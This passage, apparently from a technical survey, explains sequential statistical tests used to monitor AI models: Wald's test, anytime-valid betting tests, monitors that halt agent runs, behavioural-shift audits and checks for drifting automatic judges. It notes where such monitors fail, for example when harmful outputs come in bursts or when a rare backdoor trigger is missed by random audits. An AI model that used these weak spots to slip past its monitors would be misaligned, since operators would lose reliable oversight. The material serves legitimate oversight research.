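- The false-alarm rate approaches its target as the burn-in grows. For a burn-in of 500 or 1,000 observations, the theorem gives no limit on the error.
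- When the false-alarm target is very strict, the expected time to an alarm is close to that of Wald's test designed for the true effect, which is the best possible. For small effects at an ordinary target, the time limit they prove is about twice the figure known for independent data from a standard family of distributions.

Bibaut and colleagues tested the false-alarm guarantee on independent yes-or-no data with an event rate of 3%, in streams of up to 100 million observations. Without a burn-in, the false-alarm rate of mixture tests exceeded the 5% target, probably because early totals of rare events are far from normally distributed. The false-alarm rate approached the target as the burn-in grew. With weights concentrated on small effects (τ = 0.1), it stayed within the target even after a short burn-in, because such weights make early alarms difficult to trigger.

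They also resampled data from a Netflix experiment on the delay before a video starts, with a burn-in of 1,000 observations. In one simulated stream, their tests stopped shortly after the burn-in, while a test with an exact guarantee needed almost 10,000 observations. Across 1,000 streams, the exact test usually took a little under ten times as long as theirs. Both studies drew their observations independently, so only the theorem supports the claim about dependent data. For yes-or-no labels with a one-sided null hypothesis, the chatbot's operator already has an exact guarantee and doesn't need a burn-in.

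### One boundary or two

Tests based on Ville's inequality usually have only an upper boundary, and an operator needs no maximum sample size or schedule of looks. If reviewers run out of time when the wealth is $12, they can resume from $12 later. They can also carry wealth over from one audit to the next, as long as they include the audits that lost money.

The main drawback is that such a test can't accept a model; it can only raise an alarm or continue. Ho and Thomas agree that Wald's test is itself an early always-valid test, but they defend its second boundary because it lets the test stop and accept. Most of Atlassian's experiments ended at that boundary. Ho and Thomas also want to state in advance how likely the test is to detect an effect large enough to matter. Popular anytime-valid methods don't combine an acceptance boundary with a detection probability stated in advance.

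In practice, operators usually stop an anytime-valid test at some limit and treat the absence of an alarm as acceptance. This can't add false alarms, because every stream that reaches the boundary by response 400 also reaches it in an unlimited test. It does add misses, because some streams from a bad model would have reached the boundary only later. Without a limit, the one-boundary chatbot test would eventually detect every model with a constant rate of 3%. The table compares it with Wald's test when both end at 400 responses and default to "acceptable":

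| Test | False alarms at 1% | Misses at 3% | Average responses reviewed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's boundaries, 18 and 0.105 | 3.1% | 19.8% | 210 |
| Upper boundary only, at 20 | 3% | 18% | 390 |

The error rates are nearly the same, but without a lower boundary the operator reviews almost twice as many responses from a good model. This adds a lot of reviewing when most models are good, though it may not matter if a cheap automatic classifier provides the labels.

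Wald's lower boundary can also be read as a bet. A second bettor backs a rate of 1% at odds that are fair for 3%, and their wealth is 1/λ. If the operator accepts the model when this bettor reaches $10, the probability of wrongly accepting it is at most 10%. Combining the two bets gives Wald's test with boundaries of 20 and 0.1, so a test based on betting can also accept early.

The second bettor's odds, however, are fair or worse only if the conditional rate never falls below 3%. A bad model can easily break this condition by producing its harmful responses in bursts. In the clustered chain with a long-run rate of 3%, the conditional rate is 1.5% after every harmless response, which is why misses reached 36%. An operator can often justify the first guarantee's condition, that a good model's conditional rate never exceeds 1%, but will find this one harder to justify.

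A confidence sequence also allows early acceptance. In the example with 10 harmful responses among 1,000, its upper end is 2.8%, so the operator can rule out a rate of 3% and stop. Ho and Thomas point out that this does not guarantee a particular chance of detecting a specified effect. They mention a method by Koning and van Meer (2026) that allows early stopping with the full power of a fixed-sample test, but it makes some interim decisions at random, which decision-makers may not accept.

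In Ho and Thomas's stress tests, the false-alarm rate of a mixture SPRT, which is anytime-valid, stayed below 5% in the scenarios where their two-boundary test exceeded its 5% target. The two-boundary test relies on estimated quantities, so its score is not an exact martingale and Ville's inequality doesn't cover it. Under ordinary conditions, the mixture SPRT had a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, compared with 3.3% for the two-boundary test. This gave it more room for error but also makes it slower to detect real effects.

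An operator can combine the approaches by making it optional to stop at the lower boundary. If λ falls below 0.1, reviewers can move to another model and return later, resuming from the same λ. With an upper boundary of 20, the 5% limit on false alarms still holds however often they do this. With the boundary of 16 that Ho and Thomas use, the limit for an ideal version of their test would be 6.25%. An operator who expects the rate to change still needs a CUSUM or an e-detector.

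## Stopping a single model run early

The tests so far count each response, conversation or run as one observation. A monitor can also work inside a single run, scoring each step of an agent's work or of a model's written reasoning and halting the run if failure looks likely. A false alarm halts a run that would have succeeded, and a miss lets a failing run continue to the end.

### Dependent scores and runs of unknown length

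The scores usually come from a verifier, a model that reads everything the agent has done so far. Its score after step 6 is based on mostly the same text as its score after step 5, and a mistake at step 3 can lower every score that follows. A test that treated the scores as independent would count that mistake many times.

Runs also differ in length, so the end of the run truncates the test at a point the operator can neither choose nor predict. If the monitor accepts every run that ends without an alarm, it misses more failing runs but raises no extra false alarms. For example, it has only four chances to catch a failing run of four steps.

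### How E-valuator works

Sadhuka and colleagues base their method, E-valuator, on the ratio

λₜ = (density of the first t scores among failed runs) / (density of the same scores among successful runs),

where the density measures how probable scores close to those values are. This is Wald's likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores instead of for one score at a time.

The scores at different steps don't have to be independent. Each new score multiplies λ by a ratio of its conditional densities given the earlier scores. This makes λ a test martingale on successful runs, like the correct likelihood ratio for clustered responses. By Ville's inequality, the chance that λ ever reaches 1/α on a successful run is at most α.

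In practice nobody knows the two densities, so the operator has to learn the ratio from examples:

1. Collect runs from the setting where the monitor will operate, score every step, and label each run by whether its final answer was correct.
2. For each step t, use half of these runs to train a simple classifier that estimates q, the probability of success given the first t scores.
3. Convert q into a ratio by Bayes' rule: λₜ ≈ (1 − q)/q × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of runs that succeed.
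4. Choose a threshold, and halt any new run whose λₜ reaches it.

If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives a run a 25% chance of success after its third step, λ is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. With a 5% target, the anytime threshold 1/α is 20, so the run continues. The monitor would halt it once the estimated chance of success fell to 7%.

The classifier for step t learns only from runs that reached step t, while π comes from all runs. The ratio therefore includes evidence from the run's length. If failing agents tend to keep trying, a run still going at step 20 looks more likely to fail for that reason alone.

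#### The calibrated threshold

The guarantee for the threshold 1/α holds only if the learned ratio equals the true one. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that an estimated ratio can average more than 1 under the null hypothesis, which makes the bets favourable to the gambler. E-valuator also uses separate classifiers whose errors at different steps need not be consistent, so the sequence of ratios might not be a martingale even if each ratio averaged exactly 1 at its own step.

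The calibrated variant sets its threshold using the other half of the labelled runs. It records the highest λ that each successful run in that half reached and places the threshold near the top of these values. For a 5% target, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for a false-alarm rate of at most 4.5% and allow a 0.5% chance that an unlucky set of calibration runs produces a threshold that breaks that limit. With 1,000 successful runs, about 28 may exceed the threshold, and with 116, none may. With fewer than 116, no threshold qualifies, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

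This guarantee holds however badly the classifiers estimate the ratio, because calibration uses the monitor's measured behaviour on successful runs. Poor estimates only make the monitor miss more failures. As with Greenberg and Mannor's replayed episodes, calibration runs and new runs must be drawn independently from the same distribution. If a model update makes successful runs longer, or changes their style in a way that lowers the verifier's scores, false alarms can rise even if the success rate stays the same.

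*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) avoids this dependence on calibration data in a different setting, where a person checks a model's claim against a list of requirements. Checking a randomly chosen requirement limits how often a false claim can pass, whatever the model's past behaviour, but an agent's run seldom has such a list of requirements.

### What E-valuator achieved

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the calibrated variant on three datasets of mathematics problems and three of general, medical or academic questions. Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, use software tools, and their verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored their steps by writing down a probability of success. The third agent was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, and its verifier was a process-reward model, which is trained to rate reasoning steps. The verifiers were weak, ranking a successful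 run above a failed one only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset.

The calibrated variant kept its false-alarm rate within the target on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the results for a 40% target were:

| Monitor | Successful runs halted | Failed runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| Halt when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
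| Learned ratio, randomised 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Few operators would accept losing two in five successful runs, so the 40% column is more useful for comparing methods than for guiding deployment.

The randomised threshold is 1/α until the last step, when the monitor multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1. With a 5% false-alarm limit, the threshold starts at 20, so a run that ends with λ at 10 has a 50% chance of an alarm. The false-alarm rate stays within the limit if λ is exact. With learned ratios, the rate exceeded the limit on four of the six datasets, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to estimation error.

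Stopping runs with low scores can halt many successful ones even when the scores are well calibrated. A calibrated score of 0.005 means that 0.5% of runs with that score succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues imagine a calibrated verifier that gives 99% of runs a score of 0.005 and the rest a score of 0.5. Among 100,000 runs, 495 of the low-scoring ones succeed and 500 of the high-scoring ones do. Halting every run that scores below 0.01 therefore stops about half of all successful runs, although the operator might have expected to stop 1% of them.

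#### Tokens saved

On the MATH dataset, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57% of the problems when every run finished. When E-valuator stopped runs early, the model solved 49% and used 84% of the tokens (the units of text that a model generates and providers charge for). Monitors that applied a threshold to the verifier's raw or calibrated score needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

This result is only slightly better than skipping problems at random. An operator who randomly skipped 16% of the problems would also use about 84% of the tokens and would keep 84% of the correct answers, compared with E-valuator's 86%. Sadhuka and colleagues' best case is better, with up to 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens. The other monitors did so badly because they halted successful runs too, and so late that they saved almost no tokens.

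The method needs a few hundred labelled runs. With only 100 on MATH, the results became noisier. Half of those runs are used for the classifiers, and the other half contains about 28 successful runs, which is too few for the method to raise any alarm when the target is below about 15%.

### A single calibrated score threshold

A much simpler monitor halts the run as soon as one score falls below a fixed value. Schirmer and colleagues set this value from n labelled successful runs. For each candidate value, they count the runs that ever score below it, and they choose the highest value for which

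(count + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

With 100 successful calibration runs and a 5% target, the threshold may halt at most four of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version replaces the count of halted runs with an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate, which keeps the rate within the target for all but a small, chosen fraction of calibration sets.

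Schirmer and colleagues compared both simple thresholds with E-valuator on MATH, using the same process-reward scores for every monitor. The anytime version of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit at the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral-7B, a small model that solves 26% of the problems, but stayed within the limit on Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90%. The calibrated version of E-valuator and both simple thresholds met their guarantees on both models. The stricter simple threshold caught about as many failures as the calibrated E-valuator. Both simple thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through the run, well before either version of E-valuator.

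Mistral's low success rate probably contributed to the excess. When 26% of runs succeed, λ is 10 at an estimated failure probability of 96.6% and reaches 20 at 98.3%, so an error of less than two percentage points in the estimate can double λ. When 90% succeed, the estimate has to rise from 53% to 69% for λ to double from 10 to 20.

#### What the comparison says about sequential tests

Ville's inequality covers only exact ratios, so the excess false alarms don't contradict it. They are evidence against using the 1/α threshold with a learned ratio, at least at strict targets.

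The simple threshold is a sequential test because it checks every score and stops at the first low one, and its calibration covers all the checks together. The comparison tests whether a learned ratio adds anything to the latest score. If the verifier scores each step using the whole run so far, its latest score already summarises the earlier steps, and modelling the score history may add little. It might add more if the verifier scored each step in isolation.

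Sadhuka and colleagues got a different result on nearly the same question. Their calibrated threshold on the raw score halted 36% of failed HotpotQA runs, less than half as many as E-valuator did. The verifiers differed, and the one on HotpotQA wrote its probabilities as text. Such a verifier may repeat a few round numbers, in which case no threshold could have used close to the full 40% allowance.

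Results on harmful outputs also varied with the verifier. On FineHarm, a dataset of single responses, a verifier trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful ones, and the simple thresholds did best. On conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, a general-purpose safety classifier caught fewer than 80%, and the calibrated E-valuator did best. Replacing the process-reward scores on MATH with Mistral's confidence in its own words, which takes no extra computation, cut the share of failures caught at a 30% target from over 90% to around 50%, a larger difference than the choice between monitors made.

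The finding about earlier alarms could mislead, because the average covers only the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches difficult failures late in the run will look slower than one that misses them.

Unlike E-valuator, the simple method lets an operator limit misses by calibrating on failed runs instead of successful ones. The operator must then accept whatever false-alarm rate results, which may suit someone who cares mostly about catching harmful runs.

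### Thresholds that change towards a deadline

Many runs have a maximum length, such as a cap on tool calls. An operator might require stronger evidence to stop a run early, because early scores are noisy, or weaker evidence, because stopping early saves the most. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies both options for robots and other controlled systems.

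A barrier certificate assigns each state a danger value, which is at least 1 outside the safe region. If the expected value never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting value. Engineers often learn the certificate from data, so it may be wrong in the real environment. At each step, the monitor bets that the danger value will rise, multiplying its wealth by 1 + b × (change in value), with b ≥ 0 chosen beforehand. If the certificate is correct, these bets have no expected profit, so the false-alarm limit needs no calibration runs.

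For a run of at most K steps, the monitor raises the alarm at step t if its wealth reaches

a^(K − t)/α.

With a = 1 this is the usual constant threshold. With a above 1 the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α at the deadline, and with a below 1 it starts low and rises to 1/α.

Expected wealth when the test stops is at most 1, and an alarm at step s requires wealth of at least a^(K − s)/α. Adding up over all steps gives

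Σ a^(K − s) × P(alarm at step s) ≤ α.

If a is at least 1, every weight in this sum is at least 1, so the false-alarm probability over the whole run is at most α. If a is below 1, the smallest weight is a^(K − 1), and the limit rises to α/a^(K − 1). For 400 steps and α = 5%:

| Threshold | Wealth needed at the start | Halfway | At the deadline | Limit on false alarms over the run | Highest observed rate |
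|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1,090 | 148 | 20 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Rising | 7.4 | 12 | 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% |

The observed rates come from a simulated system with a correct certificate. Each is the worst rate among 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs per state.

The falling threshold can never raise an alarm before the constant one does, and its limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is no lower. But it makes early false alarms rarer, with at most a 0.7% chance of one by the halfway point. Cao and colleagues also show that if a fixed schedule dips below 1/α at any step, it cannot keep the chance of a false alarm to at most α for every possible betting process, because a gambler could stake everything on that step.

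A calibrated monitor is not subject to this restriction, because its guarantee only has to hold for one distribution of runs, not for every possible betting process. An operator of E-valuator could choose any threshold schedule, including one that starts low, and then raise or lower the whole schedule until successful calibration runs rarely cross it.

Cao and colleagues tested the rising threshold on a simulated robot arm, with α at 10% and at most 300 steps, which gives a whole-run limit of about 27%. They injected faults such as rotated movement commands. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe workspace. Stopping the arm at each alarm reduced this to 19 with the rising threshold, 40 with the constant one and 65 with the falling one. No fault-free run raised an alarm. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor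 had gathered enough evidence.

### Setting the false-alarm target from costs

The usual 5% target has no connection to the cost of halting a good run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate the false-alarm rate at which a monitor stops being worthwhile. They study models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. When the monitor raises an alarm, the operator resets the robot and starts again. The break-even rate is

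f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per failure caught) / (cost per false alarm),

where p is the share of runs that fail without a monitor and d is the share of those failures that the monitor catches.

In one setting, 13.7% of runs failed, all by reaching the limit of 220 steps. The monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had stopped making progress. It caught 88% of failures, at step 133 on average, which saved an average of 87 steps per caught failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use one reset as their unit and count a typical successful run of 97 steps as 0.1 resets, so each caught failure saves about 0.09 resets. Stopping a failing run early doesn't add a reset, since a failed run needs one anyway.

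A false alarm costs one reset, plus about 0.30 for completing the task from a fresh start, minus about 0.06 for the steps that the halted run no longer has to take. The total is 1.24, so a single false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 caught failures. The break-even rate is

0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897/1.24 = 1.01%.

The threshold had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% on validation runs, but its rate on new runs was 7.25%. Both figures are far above the break-even rate, so using the monitor was worse than never intervening. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%. The break-even comparison must use the realised rate, which can be much further from the target than it was here. Another monitor with a 5% target halted 26.5% of successful runs.

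These results depend on the failure rate and on the response to an alarm. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the robot's control until 34% of runs failed, one monitor did reduce costs. The monitors' excess costs fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when the reset was replaced with a scripted recovery attempt, in which the robot pauses, releases the object if necessary and pulls back. The study was done entirely in simulation with assumed costs, but the conclusion about the progress monitor stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumed cost of time from half to five times its main value.

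Restarting a language-model agent is usually cheaper than resetting a robot. Suppose each run costs $10, the operator repeats failed runs until one succeeds, and the monitor catches 60% of failures halfway, saving $5 each. If 10% of runs fail, completing the task from a fresh start costs $11.11 on average. A false alarm halfway through a good run costs that $11.11 minus the $5 saved by not finishing the run, or $6.11. The monitor breaks even if it stops 5.5% of good runs. This break-even rate rises to 14% if 30% of runs fail and falls to 1.2% if only 2% do, so a monitor for a more reliable agent must have a lower false alarm rate to save money.

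The calculation changes if failing runs do damage as well as waste time. In the robot example, if each failure caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets and an alarm always came in time to prevent it, the monitor with the 7.25% rate would break even.

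## Watching a deployed model across many runs

A monitor inside one run can halt that run, but it can't show whether the model as a whole has got worse. For that, an operator has to look at many runs. These runs can come from an auditor's test prompts or from real users' conversations, and the choice determines what the stated error rates mean.

### Test prompts and live traffic

Suppose an auditor draws prompts at random from a fixed set, with replacement, and sends each one to an unchanging model in a new conversation. The responses are then independent, and each has the same probability of being harmful, equal to the model's average rate over the set, even if some prompts are far more dangerous than others. Wald's limits on false alarms and misses therefore both apply. For the suite of 55 prompts in which the model always fails the last one, Wald's test needs about 330 responses on average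 if the auditor draws prompts at random, compared with more than 18,000 if the auditor replays them in order.

The verdict covers only the prompts in the set. Suppose a model always fails on the same 1% of possible prompts, and an auditor picks 55 prompts at random and keeps reusing them. About 32% of such sets contain one failing prompt, a failure rate of 1.8%, and another 10% contain at least two, a rate of at least 3.6%. Averaged over all possible sets, the test raises an alarm about 23% of the time, even though the model's overall failure rate is acceptable. Drawing a fresh prompt each time avoids this problem.

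The measured harmful rate also depends on the mix of topics. In the earlier example, the rate is 10% on prompts about dangerous subjects, 0.5% on the rest and about 1% overall. An auditor who takes half the prompts from dangerous subjects will measure 5.25% on the same model, and one who leaves those subjects out will measure 0.5%.

Labelling live traffic measures the rate that users experience, but live responses are seldom independent, partly because users adapt to earlier ones, as Xie points out. If the operator takes responses in order of arrival, the limit on false alarms holds only while the rate conditional on earlier responses stays at or below 1%, which is hard to verify.

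An operator who can wait does better to draw responses at random from a completed log, such as one week's traffic. Both of Wald's limits then hold for that week, however much the harmful responses cluster. But a weekly rate can hide a short incident. If half of all responses are harmful for one hour, the weekly rate rises only from 1% to about 1.3%, which the test will usually accept.

| Source of the responses | What the verdict covers | Guarantee |
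|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a prompt set, unchanging model | The average rate over that set | Limits on false alarms and misses |
| Random draws from a completed log | The traffic in that log | Limits on false alarms and misses |
| Live responses in order of arrival | The conditional rate during monitoring | Limit on false alarms if that rate never exceeds 1% |

### Wald's test for agent pass rates

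Bhardwaj's AgentAssay framework applies Wald's test directly to repeated runs of an agent on one test scenario. If p is the agent's pass rate, the hypotheses are

H₀: p ≥ θ and H₁: p ≤ θ − δ,

where θ is the required pass rate and δ is the smallest fall worth detecting. The boundaries are Wald's. With θ = 90%, δ = 10 percentage points and the usual 5% and 10% error targets, each pass lowers the log ratio by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693. The agent is acceptable after 20 passes in a row, and each failure postpones that verdict by about seven runs, counting itself.

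For this example, Bhardwaj reports that a fixed-sample test needs 109 runs, while Wald's test needs on average 52 if the pass rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. The figure of 34 appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives about 54. Wald's test therefore saves about half the runs when the agent has got worse, not the stated 69%.

Across four models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code), Wald's test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed-sample test. It always stopped at 22 because the agents passed every run. The 78% is therefore the saving for the shortest possible acceptance, like the chatbot test's 72% saving when its first 111 responses are all harmless. Accepting an agent that sometimes fails would take more runs. No pass rate fell during the experiment, so it did not measure how often the test misses a real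 decline.

Bhardwaj also reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of features such as its token count and sequence of steps, then tests whether the average fingerprint has changed. This test flagged a change 86% of the time using about 20 runs, while the pass-rate tests flagged none. Bhardwaj has not yet run experiments with deliberately induced regressions, so the 86% can't be checked against a known change. An agent's fingerprint can also change without the agent getting worse at its task.

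#### Assumptions behind the optimality claim

Bhardwaj claims the test is optimal, citing the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem. The theorem proves this only at the two pass rates θ and θ − δ, not across the ranges in the hypotheses, and it assumes independent runs with a constant pass rate.

Agent testing can easily violate the last condition. Some providers store responses and reuse them for identical inputs. In the extreme case, every run of a scenario repeats the first, so an agent with an 80% pass rate would pass all its runs 80% of the time, and the miss rate would be 80% instead of 10%. Bhardwaj recommends varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) and finishing each test before the provider is likely to update the model. But varying the temperature changes what the test measures, because the pass rate becomes an average over several temperatures.

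A team with many scenarios also has to limit false alarms across the whole suite. If 50 independent scenarios all have a pass rate of exactly 90% and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Reducing the target rate for each test to 0.1% brings that chance below 5%. A test then takes about 62 runs on average instead of 54 when the agent's pass rate is 90%, but detecting a fall to 80% takes about 133.

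### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A model's pass rate can stay the same while its other behaviour changes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. The test is meant for a company that keeps training its model, or a regulator who certified one version and can only send prompts to the current one.

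The auditor sends each prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates each output between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. Call the scores b for the old version and b′ for the new one. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network and ε is a tolerance. The network learns from earlier prompts which scores the old version produces more often than the new one, so the bet improves as data arrive. Its values stay strictly between −½ and ½, which keeps the wealth positive.

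The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε, where the distance is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type can achieve. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is therefore at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. By Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 gives a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. The two outputs for one prompt can depend on each other in any way, but the prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

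#### Toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change at all, with ε = 0. They trained away the safety behaviour of three models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and saved ten versions of each during the training. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected the change almost 80% of the time even in the Llama versions closest to the original, and they needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They ran that comparison only 24 times per model, so a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm for each.

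The tolerance has no natural unit, so the auditor must set it by measuring a change that would be acceptable. Richter and colleagues used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, about 0.0038. At that tolerance, they detected all five versions they had trained on unrelated tasks, using tests with 4,000 prompts. Detection became rarer as they raised the tolerance towards each version's true distance. For one version, three of 24 tests raised an alarm at tolerances above its estimated distance. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

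For translation, they set ε to about 0.0072, the change that results from adding worked examples to the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. Nearly all of 32 tests detected the difference after 100 prompts. The alarms correctly signalled a change, but that change was an improvement, with an average score of 0.297 for Aya compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. An operator who wants to detect only deterioration needs a one-sided test.

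Richter and colleagues caution that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, an audit of 4,000 random prompts has a 4% chance of including it.

### When the judge changes

All these tests depend on a person or program to label the outputs. Suppose an automatic judge catches 90% of a chatbot's harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones. If 1% of the chatbot's responses are harmful, the rate appears to be 1.1%. If an update makes the judge stricter, so that it wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, the apparent rate jumps to 2.9% although the chatbot hasn't changed. The sequential test will probably raise an alarm, and more data won't correct the mistake.

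*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of examples, called anchors, that people have already scored. While the main monitor checks the product's scores for a fall, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. A separate betting process tracks the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Its null hypothesis is that this gap hasn't changed since monitoring began.

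#### The two-process rule

The verdict depends on which alarms go off and when:

- If neither process raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor process raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within W items afterwards, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor process stays quiet for the next W items, the verdict is "system", meaning that the product has changed.

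The anchors and their human scores never change, so changes to the product cannot affect the gap. If only the product has changed, the probability of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is therefore at most the anchor process's false-alarm limit, which Li set at 10%. This bound holds for any W and any traffic pattern.

The guarantee doesn't cover the opposite mistake, attributing a change in the judge to the product. A stricter judge lowers both the product's and the anchors' scores, and the rule attributes the drop to the product if the main monitor signals a change more than W items before the anchor process does. The probability of this mistake depends on how often the judge rescores anchors and how large the change is. A "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a change in the product, since the rule gives the same verdict when both have changed.

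Li treats the starting gap on the anchors as known exactly because the experiments reuse stored scores. A live judge may score the same example differently on different occasions, so one pass over the anchors gives a slightly wrong starting value, and a monitor that runs long enough will report that error as a change. The anchor process won't detect a judge that has become stricter only on a topic missing from the anchors.

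#### Experiments with two real judge changes

Li used two datasets with human scores, one of assistant responses and one of summaries. Li simulated 60 streams per condition, each with 1,200 items and a change after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The rule attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams of assistant responses, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it.

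The harder case was a new prompt that told the same judge to score more strictly. The table gives the number of streams, out of 120, in which the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product alone. The product had also got worse in half of them.

| Waiting period W | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The rule did better on summaries because the new prompt lowered their scores further, so the anchor process reacted sooner. A longer wait reduces mistakes but delays the response to a real decline in the product. The rule did much worse with fewer anchors. With 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items, and a wait of 50 items, it wrongly reported a product decline in 48 of 60 streams of assistant responses in which the only change was an artificially harsher judge.

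Li also ran an ordinary 5% test on a moving window of the same anchor scores, repeating it after every new score, and describes this as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant responses in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the anchor process.

### Choosing which answers to label

Human labels avoid the problem of a changing judge but cost more. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses an automatic judge to decide which answers people should label. Its method, SOLD, compares two versions of a model on a fixed pool of prompts. The outcome Y for a prompt is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average outcome θ is the change in accuracy. SOLD decides whether accuracy has improved by more than a tolerance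 δ, worsened by more than δ, or changed by no more than δ.

For every prompt, the judge supplies a predicted outcome m. The average prediction over the pool, μ, is known before anyone labels anything. SOLD then draws a prompt at r times the rate of uniform sampling, a person labels it, and the result gives the estimate

Z = μ + (Y − m)/r.

Dividing by r gives more weight to prompts that the method seldom draws. As long as every prompt has some chance of selection, Z equals θ on average, however wrong the judge is. To test the null hypothesis that θ is at most δ, SOLD multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where λ is the size of the bet. Four such tests cover the three decisions. At most two of their null hypotheses can lead to a wrong decision, so each test rejects its null hypothesis only when its wealth reaches 2/α. This keeps the total error probability at or below α whenever labelling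 stops.

#### Why confident predictions still need labels

Neyman allocation labels the answers the judge is least certain about, to minimise the variance of the estimate. It can work badly in a betting test, because a bet must never be able to make the wealth negative.

Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, so m is about 0.985. If the label is −1, it is 1.985 below the prediction. At one tenth of the uniform sampling rate, that label would lower Z by nearly 20. The bet λ therefore has to stay below about 1/20, even if such a label never occurs.

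Zhou and colleagues show that the growth rate of the log wealth is at most

(θ − δ)/(H − μ + δ),

where H is the largest value in the pool of the possible shortfall divided by r. If θ and μ are both 0.04 above the tolerance, the limit in this example is about 0.002 per draw, and reaching a wealth of 20 takes roughly 1,500 draws or more. With uniform sampling, the corresponding figure is about 150. SOLD avoids the problem by drawing each prompt at a rate at least proportional to its possible shortfall.

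#### The lower bound and the measured savings

Let G* be the highest growth rate that any labelling design can achieve. If a test rejects a false null hypothesis with probability at least 1 − ω, its expected number of draws is at least

((1 − ω) log(1/α) − log 2) / G*.

As α approaches zero, SOLD's expected number of draws approaches the lower bound log(1/α)/G*, so no competing test within the bound's scope can do better in the limit. At α = 5%, the log 2 term alone leaves a 23% gap between the two expressions. The bound applies only to tests that use judge-corrected estimates and control false alarms for a wider class of data than fixed pools. It is also expressed in draws, but the operator pays for labels and can reuse a label when the same prompt is drawn again.

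The table shows how many labels other methods needed for each label that SOLD used. The simulations used correctly calibrated judges. EVOUNA contains human-marked answers from question-answering systems, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test.

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, with the judge's correction | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Uniform sampling, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
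| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

On EVOUNA, the methods that used the judge needed between 1.28 and 2.75 times as many labels as SOLD. Most of the saving in the table comes from using the judge's predictions, and choosing the prompts optimally saves a further 14% in the simulations and 26% on MMLU-Pro. Neyman allocation can need more labels as the judge improves. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate judge and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one.

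No method made a wrong decision in the 28,800 runs on real data. SOLD's guarantee relies only on its random draws, so it holds however the outcomes in the pool depend on one another. As with an auditor's prompt set, the decision applies only to that pool.

### Inputs that shift and models that adapt

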